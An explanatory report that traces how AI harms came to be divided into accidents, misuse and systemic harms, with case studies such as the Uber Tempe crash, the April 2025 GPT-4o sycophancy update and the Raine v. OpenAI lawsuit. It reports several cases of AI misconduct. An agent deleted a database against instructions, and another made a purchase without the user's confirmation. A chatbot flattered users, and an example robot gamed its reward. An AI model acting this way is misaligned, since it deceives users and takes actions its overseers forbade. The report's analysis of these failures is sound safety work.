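# The division of AI safety into accidents, misuse and other harms, and the place of adversarial robustness

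## How the division into accidents, misuse and other harms arose

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field commonly sort that harm into three categories. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way that neither the people responsible for it nor its users intended. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a system to cause harm. The third category covers other harms, such as job losses across an occupation when many employers adopt AI tools that work as intended. The distinction matters because each category needs different remedies. An engineer can correct a faulty design, but that does not stop a fraudster whose tool works well, and neither correcting designs nor policing misuse does much for people who have lost their jobs because employers adopted AI.

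The division is about ten years old, and nobody planned it as a whole. Researchers wrote about accidents first and about malicious use two years later. Others then named the harms that neither category covered.

### Harm, hazard, risk and incident

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on advanced AI and was written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its glossary defines a hazard as any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A driverless car that cannot recognise a tilted stop sign is therefore a hazard, and the risk depends on how often the car meets such signs and how bad the resulting crash would be. The glossary does not define harm, which is used here in its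 ordinary sense of damage to people's lives, health, property or rights, or to the institutions they depend on.

The glossary also has no entry for "incident", but it defines incident reporting as the sharing of cases in which an AI system has failed or been misused in a potentially harmful way. An incident is therefore one such case, whether or not anyone was harmed. A slow fall in the hiring of young writers involves no failure or misuse, so it would never appear in a register of incidents. The glossary's entry for the safety of an AI system also leaves out harms of the third kind, because it defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions".

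Several parties can cause or suffer the harm. When a shop's website offers a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's model, the company that built the model is the developer, the shop is the deployer, and the customer is the user. An outside attacker has no legitimate role but interferes with the system, for instance by planting text on a web page that the chatbot will read. A bystander neither offers nor uses the system but can still be harmed by it, like a person whose voice a scammer clones or a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. One organisation can have several of these roles, as when a developer sells its own chatbot, and a user can become an attacker.

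Harm caused by the AI system itself is harder to classify. AI agents plan, use tools such as a web browser and pursue a goal with little human oversight, and they can take a harmful step that no person chose. People disagree about whether such a system has intentions of its own, and the answer affects whether the harm counts as an accident.

According to Bengio and colleagues, developers of these systems first collect and filter a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights) on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, adjusting the weights to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for outputs that people prefer, and they can also train it to refuse certain requests. They then join the model to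 other components, such as a chat interface and a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Trained refusal, filters and limits on access are all safeguards. After testing, a developer may offer the model through its own servers, where it can monitor how people use the model, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them. Developers continue to monitor and update their systems after release.

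Programmers do not write the rules by which a machine learning (ML) model acts. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that the safety methods of ordinary software will not carry over to ML. Developers train and test a model on particular cases, which shows little about how it will act in other cases, and a short patch cannot remove all its errors.

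### From accidents to a three-part scheme

Ten years ago, "AI safety" in public discussion often meant little more than preventing accidents. Amodei, Olah and colleagues noted this usage in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which is about accidents. They wanted to shift the discussion from speculation about superintelligent machines to faults that researchers could study with the methods of the time.

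"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident in two slightly different ways. The shorter definition is unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real system. In the longer one, a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The longer definition doesn't require poor design, so it also covers harm from a system that competent people designed with care.

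Amodei and colleagues then sort accidents by where in the process things went wrong, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as their example. The designer may specify the wrong objective, so that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, so that the robot has to guess whether an object on the floor is litter or somebody's phone. Or the objective may be right but the learning may fail, as when the robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or carries habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the paper's five research problems with real deployments, looking for aspects of each case that the 2016 definitions do not capture.

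"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) ends with a short list of related problems other than accidents: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. "Abuse", the use of ML systems to attack or harm people, is an early version of the later category of misuse. "Policy" includes the economic and social consequences of the technology, an early version of the category of other harms. A footnote distinguishes abuse from security. A criminal who fools a face recognition system is attacking someone else's legitimate system, which is a security problem, whereas one who trains a program to break into websites controls the system that does the harm, which is abuse.

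Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered the second of these subjects at length. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford and has 26 authors, including Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper. It defines malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Its examples include criminals who train machines to hack, armed groups that turn consumer drones into weapons, and governments that use AI for surveillance and repression. The definition covers both attackers who deploy an AI system and attackers who compromise someone else's, the two cases that the 2016 footnote distinguishes.

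The terms did not yet have agreed meanings. Brundage and colleagues treat AI safety as a neighbouring field concerned with unintended harm, which excludes malicious use. They also call algorithmic bias an unintentional form of misuse, whereas most people would now call it an accident because nobody wanted the result.

The 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" left out two kinds of threat, and these omissions mattered more for what followed than the threats it covered. It excluded indirect threats to security, such as those that could follow from mass unemployment. It also excluded threats that come from the interaction of non-malicious actors, such as competing groups that cut corners on safety to gain an advantage, or a conflict that spirals out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster. The report called these threats real, important and urgent, and left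 them for further study.

Allan Dafoe, one of the 26, soon returned to that gap. By early 2019, according to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), the split between misuse and accidents had become a prevailing approach. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, arguing that some risks stay much the same even if any one person behaves better. They presented it as a way to look at any risk, including one that at first seems to be simply an accident or misuse, rather than as a third category. They also defined misuse more broadly than Brundage and colleagues had, as the unethical use of AI, with malicious use as its clearest case.

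In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* the remainder has become a category in its own right. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, under three headings:

- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content for crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** failures of reliability, such as invented information or flawed code, and loss of control, in which systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.
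- **Systemic risks:** effects of wide deployment on labour markets and on human autonomy, that is, people's capacity to form their own beliefs and act on them.

The experts warn that the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition covered. A harm's absence from the list therefore does not mean that the experts thought it unimportant.

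The headings also do not match the older terms exactly. A malfunction is any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, even a wrong answer that hurts nobody, whereas an accident requires harm. "Systemic risk" has a different meaning in the European Union's AI Act, where it refers to risks of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The place of loss of control is also debatable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, separates accidents from misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

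### Kinds of harm and kinds of technical work

All of these schemes sort problems by how harm arises. Researchers also sort their work by the technical problem they are trying to solve, and the two kinds of list are easy to confuse. The 2016 paper can cause this confusion because it lists five technical problems within a single category of harm.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made an early technical division of safety problems into specification and robustness, with an exact test for telling them apart. It describes a set of small simulated environments for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Each environment also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaves as its designers intend. If the reward and the performance function differ, the problem is one of specification,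 because the agent can earn a high reward and still do the wrong thing. If they are the same and the agent still fails, the problem is one of robustness. Gaming the reward is a specification problem. Robustness problems include those caused by distribution shift (a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it meets in use) and by adversaries.

In September 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, opened a blog on safety research with a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Ortega and Maini kept specification and robustness and added assurance, which concerns people's ability to understand and control a system while it operates. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same three groups in a series of briefs. CSET restricted "AI safety" to technical solutions and excluded matters such as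 operator training.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the work into four areas. Robustness means building models that withstand attackers and unusual events. Monitoring means detecting malicious use and unexpected behaviour. Alignment means building models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify. Systemic safety means using ML to address wider risks to how people handle ML systems, such as cyberattacks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares this agenda with the 2016 agenda and finds that the newer one widens the scope of "safety" by including monitoring and systemic effects. Systemic safety is technical work, much of it guarding against thieves and intruders, rather than the study of systemic risks that its name suggests.

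The divisions by technical work and by harm don't match one-to-one, because one technique can help against several kinds of harm. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an anomaly detector, a program that detects inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before. It can warn an operator of a hazard that nobody created on purpose and flag a malicious user trying something new. The table sets kinds of technical work against kinds of harm.

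| | Accidents | Misuse | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robustness** | A driverless car recognises a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden | A chatbot goes on refusing a dangerous request after the user rewords it or splits it into small steps | Trading programs ride out a market shock without setting one another off |
| **Monitoring** | A detector warns the operator that the system has met an unfamiliar situation | A detector flags a new kind of misuse and passes it to a person | A developer tracks whether users have stopped checking a model's answers |
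| **Alignment** | A cleaning robot steers round a vase that its instructions never mentioned | A model declines to imitate a stranger's voice for a fraud | A companion chatbot encourages its user to see friends, at the cost of shorter sessions |
| **Systemic safety** | A forecasting tool helps officials judge whether a system is fit to run a power grid | An AI-based intrusion detector keeps thieves from stealing a model | A verification tool lets rival developers check each other's safety promises |

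The right-hand column is the weakest. Its entry on trading programs comes from the Flash Crash of 2010. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that automated systems overreacted to odd market movements, then reacted to one another, and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. One could equally call this an accident, but it is listed under other harms because the damage came from the interaction of many programs, and fixing any one of them might have changed little. The other entries in the column describe technical work that could help slightly with problems whose main causes are commercial or political.

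Adversarial robustness, a system's ability to keep behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail, belongs in the top row. Leike and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both put it there, next to robustness against unusual conditions that nobody arranged. It is a property of a system, not a kind of harm like accidents and misuse, so it shouldn't have its own column. It also matters outside the misuse column, even though it involves an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a system built to withstand the worst attacks an adversary can devise may also cope better with rare events that arise by chance.

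## Accidents: harm that nobody intended

A malfunction is an accident only if it harms someone. A translation app that garbles the name of a dish on a menu has malfunctioned, but nobody is hurt. If the app drops the word "not" from a medicine label and a patient takes a dangerous dose as a result, the malfunction is an accident.

The behaviour must also be unintended, which excludes known side effects. Suppose a delivery company's routing program sends vans down a quiet street at night because that is the fastest way, and the company knows that the residents lose sleep. This harm is not an accident, because the program is doing what the company wants and the company has accepted the side effect. Failures that occur at a known rate can still be accidents. If a hospital buys a program for reading scans, knowing that it misses one tumour in a hundred, a miss that delays a patient's treatment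 is still an accident because nobody at the hospital wants the program to miss any.

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. It is a judgement on people's conduct, whereas "accident" means only that nobody intended what happened, so an accident can be caused by negligence. If the program's maker had warned that it misreads images from older scanners, and the hospital had used it with an older scanner anyway, the missed tumour would be an accident caused by negligence. It would still be an accident, but nobody would have been negligent, if no reasonable test would have exposed the fault.

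### A badly specified goal

Many accidents start with a goal that is hard to measure. A developer wants a chatbot to give helpful answers, but training requires a numerical score, so the developer chooses a measurable stand-in such as users' ratings. Training then adjusts the model to score well on the stand-in. This makes the model more helpful as long as users give higher ratings to more helpful answers, but when they rate a less helpful answer higher, training favours that answer.

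An update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, went wrong in this way in April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest advice. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the finished model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement.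 OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions, but none of them measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage it. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials partly rely on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so they were a poor way to find this fault. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

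OpenAI calls this diagnosis an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the new signal. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which OpenAI published three days earlier, gave a simpler reason, that the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI named risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance, but reported no particular injury. The update was certainly a malfunction, and it was an accident if the flattery harmed someone. Such harm is plausible for a product with so many users, but OpenAI's account does not establish it.

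### Conditions unlike training

A system with the right goal can still fail when it meets conditions unlike those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. In training, a model picks up whatever patterns lead to right answers on its examples, and some of those patterns don't hold elsewhere. A driving system trained on dry roads, for example, may learn to find its lane by the painted lines. When snow covers the lines, the system still produces steering commands, perhaps based on tyre tracks or the edge of a snowbank. Its output may not show that these commands are now guesses, and the car can cause harm by following them.

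The change can be much smaller than a snowfall. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test AI agents by altering things that should make no difference. They reword an instruction ("cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan"), reorder the fields in a database or make one of the agent's tools time out. They divide the agent's success rate after the change by its success rate before, and cap the result at 1. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks with the original wording and 60 after rewording would score 0.75. These changes are all mild, so a high score does not show that an agent could handle a new kind of task.

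### People who fail to notice or intervene

Developers often rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. That person has to be watching, recognise the failure and have enough time to act. Watching becomes harder as the system improves, because someone who has seen it work hundreds of times relaxes. Researchers call this automation complacency, and it contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018.

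A test car that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system struck a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table shows the software's record of her from then on.

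| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
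| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with no room left to steer round it; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors picked her up in good time, but the software never detected that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. It predicted that an unknown object would stay put and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only by tracking someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB gives slightly different explanations for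 this failure to classify her as a pedestrian. In one passage it blames the lack of a crosswalk and a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers, and in another it says that identifying objects is hard for any such system.

This resembles distribution shift because the car's software could not handle the situation, but the situation was familiar to Uber. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its drivers routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course prepared drivers for them.

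The car had two systems that could brake in an emergency, but neither worked that night. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had equipped it to warn the driver of a collision and brake automatically, but this function switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way of choosing between conflicting commands. Uber's own software could brake, but in an emergency it first waited a second to check that the danger was real or to let the driver take over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would set off violent manoeuvres. The software gave the driver no warning during that second. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and not just to make the impact less severe.

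Nine months before the NTSB finished its report, Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave another reason, which was that engineers turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The report confirms the worry about false alarms but not the commercial motive. The two accounts are compatible, and commercial pressure can help cause accidents, but the evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence for the technical reasons.

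Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements, the car missed her, and in the other three it slowed to under 10 miles per hour before hitting her. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

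The last safeguard was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the phone, including most of the last six seconds before the impact, and she looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let drivers note unusual events, but its records showed no such activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the woman or hit her less hard.

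The driver had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, so there was no second person who might have noticed the danger or the phone. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of self-driving car tests. Nobody intended the car to hit the pedestrian, so her death was an accident by the definition used here, even though it involved a good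 deal of carelessness.

### The dispute over the word

The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, objected to that description. In a statement printed with the board's report, he wrote that the death "was not an accident", because accidents are unforeseeable and this crash was predictable except for its time and place. The report is headed "Highway Accident Report", and the NTSB's rules forbid it to assign blame.

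AI researchers have had the same argument about much larger harms. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), AI researcher David Krueger wrote about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them. If disaster follows, he argued, calling it an accident would make an obvious risk that nobody took seriously sound like bad luck, and would absolve people who should have known better. He thought "misuse" would be wrong too, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but people are willing to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

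Several researchers replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. John Wentworth said that he associates the word with obvious risks that people failed to reduce, which is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes gave the example of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. President Carter's commission on the disaster had the word "accident" in its name, and it assigned plenty of blame in its report.

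Other comments supported Krueger. Olivier Coutu noted that road safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody was at fault. Shah himself agreed that it can have that meaning outside discussions of products and technologies. Usage differs between fields, so examples from aviation or road safety cannot show how a general audience will understand the word. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on that point.

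Rob Bensinger doubted that "recklessness" would work as a replacement, because researchers who don't feel reckless would think the warning didn't apply to them. Byrnes wanted to keep some term for a catastrophe that the people who switched on the system did not want, since newcomers often assume that the danger comes only from villains. Krueger suggested "unintentional", which keeps Byrnes's distinction but suggests innocence less strongly.

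Separating the question of intent from the question of care resolves much of this disagreement. One can call the Tempe crash an accident and still ask who was careless, as the NTSB in effect did. Krueger's more substantial complaint is about treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities, and replacing the word "accident" would not answer it. He thinks this division leads people to suppose that developers merely need to be more careful, when competition and other incentives push them to be less careful.

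### Whether ordinary safety engineering is enough

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are fairly optimistic about one kind of accident, which they call a mistake. By AGI they mean AI that matches highly skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A mistake happens when an AI system directly causes harm through a short sequence of outputs without knowing that it would. In their example, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. The term is narrower than "accident" because it leaves out unintended harm that a system causes knowingly.

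Their argument depends on the absence of an adversary. When a worn transmission line fails, no attacker is looking for gaps in the defences and changing tactics when one closes. Standard practices such as testing should therefore work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones, and those practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because they define "severe" harm as serious harm to humanity as a whole. They recommend making AI more capable, not deploying it where the stakes are extreme, using "shields" that check an action before the system takes it, and releasing systems in stages. They then leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper.

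The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less confident about such methods. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. They are also tightly coupled, so one event follows another too quickly, and with too little slack, for anybody to step in. Small faults, each harmless alone, can then combine into a disaster. An extra safety device may not help, because it is one more part that can interact with the rest. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they arise from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

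The Tempe crash fits Perrow's theory in one respect. Uber and Volvo each had a system that could brake, and because the two might have interfered with each other, the car ran with Volvo's switched off. But the remedy was simple. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and left Volvo's braking system on. It also made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for jaywalkers, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts drivers who look away. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have begun braking for the woman more than four seconds before the impact, though this is the company's judgement of its own product. Nearly all of these changes were ordinary engineering that was available before the crash, so the crash is better evidence that companies neglect such methods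 than that the methods fail.

The GPT-4o update was complex in Perrow's sense, because changes that had each looked good did damage when combined. It wasn't tightly coupled, because OpenAI could watch the effects for two days and then restore the old model. An AI agent that can act on other systems may not leave its developer time to intervene. Rabanser and colleagues report that an assistant made by Replit, a software company, deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. Withdrawing an agent afterwards does not restore the data it deleted.

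Their tests also give some reason to doubt that more capable AI will solve the problem. They ran 15 models on two sets of tasks, without any attacker, and measured reliability separately from success rate. One measure, consistency, is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because people know what to expect from both. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Another measure, predictability, compares an agent's stated confidence with its results. An agent that scores poorly on this measure cannot tell its user when to check its work.

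Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved only slightly while success rates rose much more. The leading developers' models were all about equally reliable. The paper identifies consistency and predictability as the areas most in need of work. The results come from only two sets of tasks and do not cover models released since, but they are evidence against the expectation that mistakes will disappear on their own as models improve.

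Rabanser and colleagues keep harmful errors out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. They score these errors separately by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one has a severity of 1. This score can still hide the difference between frequent minor violations and rare grave ones. An agent that breaks a rule in 8 percent of its tasks, always in a minor way, scores 0.98, and so does one that breaks a rule in 2 percent of its tasks and does grave damage each time.

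The difference matters because ag
ents' failures vary widely in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes most of them as benign and a few as catastrophic. For agents that act on outside systems or retain memory, it adds recoverability to the qualities developers should assess. The GPT-4o update could be undone within about a day, but a deleted database may be permanently lost unless someone has kept a copy.

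This evidence doesn't refute Shah and colleagues on severe harm, since losing a database is far less serious than a disaster for humanity, but it does affect how far each of their four measures can be relied on. Greater capability has so far brought little extra reliability. Shields, release in stages and keeping AI out of the most dangerous settings all limit the damage from an unreliable system, so they can help even if the next model is no better. But people have to keep applying them after a long run without trouble, and Uber took the second person out of its cars after such a run.

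## Misuse: harm that a person intended

In a case of misuse, the AI system may be working perfectly. A voice-cloning tool works correctly when it produces a convincing imitation, whether the user is a film studio or a fraudster who phones a pensioner in her grandson's voice. The fraudster's purpose makes the second case misuse, and a better tool would put the pensioner in more danger.

Everyone in the field would call the fraudster's call misuse. They disagree about whether the term also covers a developer who means harm, a buyer who uses a harmful system exactly as its maker intended, and a user who breaks the rules without meaning harm.

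### Three definitions

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", and credits the definition to the 2018 report on malicious use. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define it as a user deliberately getting an AI system to cause harm, with the added condition that this is against the developer's intent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the broadest definition, the unethical use of AI. The table applies each definition to the same five cases.

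| Case | Anderljung and Hazell: intentional use for harmful outcomes | Shah and colleagues: harmful instruction against the developer's intent | Zwetsloot and Dafoe: unethical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster clones a voice with a commercial tool | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| A government persecutes a minority with a surveillance system sold for that purpose | Misuse | Not misuse, because the developer intended it | Misuse |
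| A developer builds a model to rob banks and uses it | Misuse | Not misuse, for the same reason | Misuse |
| A carer misreads a chatbot's answer and gives a patient the wrong dose | Not misuse | Not misuse | Misuse only if the carelessness was unethical |
| A user lends a friend an account, which the terms of service forbid | Not misuse | Not misuse | Usually not misuse |

Anderljung and Hazell's wording can be read in two ways. If harm has to be the user's goal, the definition leaves out most crime. A fraudster, for example, wants money, and the victim's loss is only the means of getting it. The definition works better if the user only has to intend an outcome that is in fact harmful. Officials who use facial recognition to find and detain members of a minority would then count as misusing it, because they intend the detentions, even if they believe they are keeping order.

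Somebody still has to decide which outcomes are harmful. Anderljung and Hazell accept that this makes misuse a contentious and political concept, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would see as harmful. One of their examples is the use of AI surveillance to persecute the Uyghurs in China.

Shah and colleagues' condition about the developer's intent suits a paper on what developers can do, because a developer can train a model to refuse a fraudster but won't build safeguards against its own plans. With this condition, though, the paper's four categories don't cover all the harm that AI could do. If a developer used an obedient model to rob banks, the harm would not count as misuse, misalignment, a mistake or a structural risk.

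"Unethical use" closes that gap, but people may agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about whether the use was unethical. This report defines misuse as the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The definition applies to anyone, so it covers the fraudster, the government and the bank-robbing developer. It doesn't cover the careless carer, whose error is an accident, or the user who lends out an account. A company can forbid anything in its terms of service, so a breach shows only that the company had not permitted the use.

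### Misuse that a provider should foresee

Misuse, as the European Union's AI Act uses the term, does not require bad intent. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name.

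Suppose a company sells a program that scores job applications, and its manual tells recruiters to read every application whatever the score. A recruiter with 800 applications and one afternoon will probably reject the lowest scorers unread. Because the recruiter means no harm, this is at most carelessness under the definitions in the table, but under the Act it is misuse that the provider should have foreseen.

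The Act classes many recruitment programs as high-risk. Their providers will have to assess the risks that arise under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. They will also have to describe in the instructions any foreseeable circumstances that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. A warning in the instructions may therefore not be enough, and a provider might have to, for instance, hide the scores until the recruiter has opened each application.

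This doesn't make the provider responsible for everything a customer does. The employer, as deployer, must follow the instructions. If it uses an ordinary system for a new purpose that the Act classes as high-risk, it takes on the duties of a provider itself. Cases are difficult when the two sides disagree about what was foreseeable. The definition does not exclude deliberate abuse, and a company that sells a voice-cloning tool can foresee that some customers will be fraudsters.

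### Raine v. OpenAI

An American lawsuit partly concerns the same question. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling them. They also allege that OpenAI did nothing even though its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, they accuse the company of distributing a defective product, putting profit before child safety and failing to warn parents of known dangers.

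OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* says that in its answer to the suit, the company attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Thubron reports that OpenAI relies on its terms of service, which forbid users from seeking advice about suicide or self-harm. The company also argues that Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11, years before he used it. Its lawyers say that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). They also say that he described asking people around him for help and being ignored.

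The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response disturbing and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) replies that the complaint quotes selected parts of the chats, which need more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. The two sides' main factual claims could both be true, because a chatbot can refer someone to a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. Without the full transcripts, an outsider cannot judge how the two fitted together.

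None of the definitions in the table requires the victim to be someone other than the user, so a person who seeks help in ending his own life could count as misusing the system. This is an odd result, because the definitions are meant for people like fraudsters, whom safeguards are supposed to stop. Few people would call a suicidal teenager's behaviour unethical, and the safeguards are supposed to protect him.

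OpenAI's argument depends on a different sense of "misuse", which is use that the company neither intended nor permitted. Use can be misuse in this sense even if the company should have expected it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists foreseeable misuse, warnings and safeguards among the factors already used in product liability law to judge a design. OpenAI's own defence makes it hard to call the use unforeseeable, because a company that forbids conversations about suicide and trains its chatbot to suggest crisis resources has evidently foreseen that suicidal people will use the chatbot. OpenAI can still argue that its precautions were reasonable, or that the death had other causes.

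If the family's account is right, the harm also fits the definition of an accident, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the chatbot to encourage a suicide. Sycophancy is one possible cause. In their petition to have the cases heard together, the plaintiffs in seven other suits allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to mirror and affirm users' emotions. The faulty GPT-4o update described earlier cannot explain Adam's death, because OpenAI released it two weeks afterwards.

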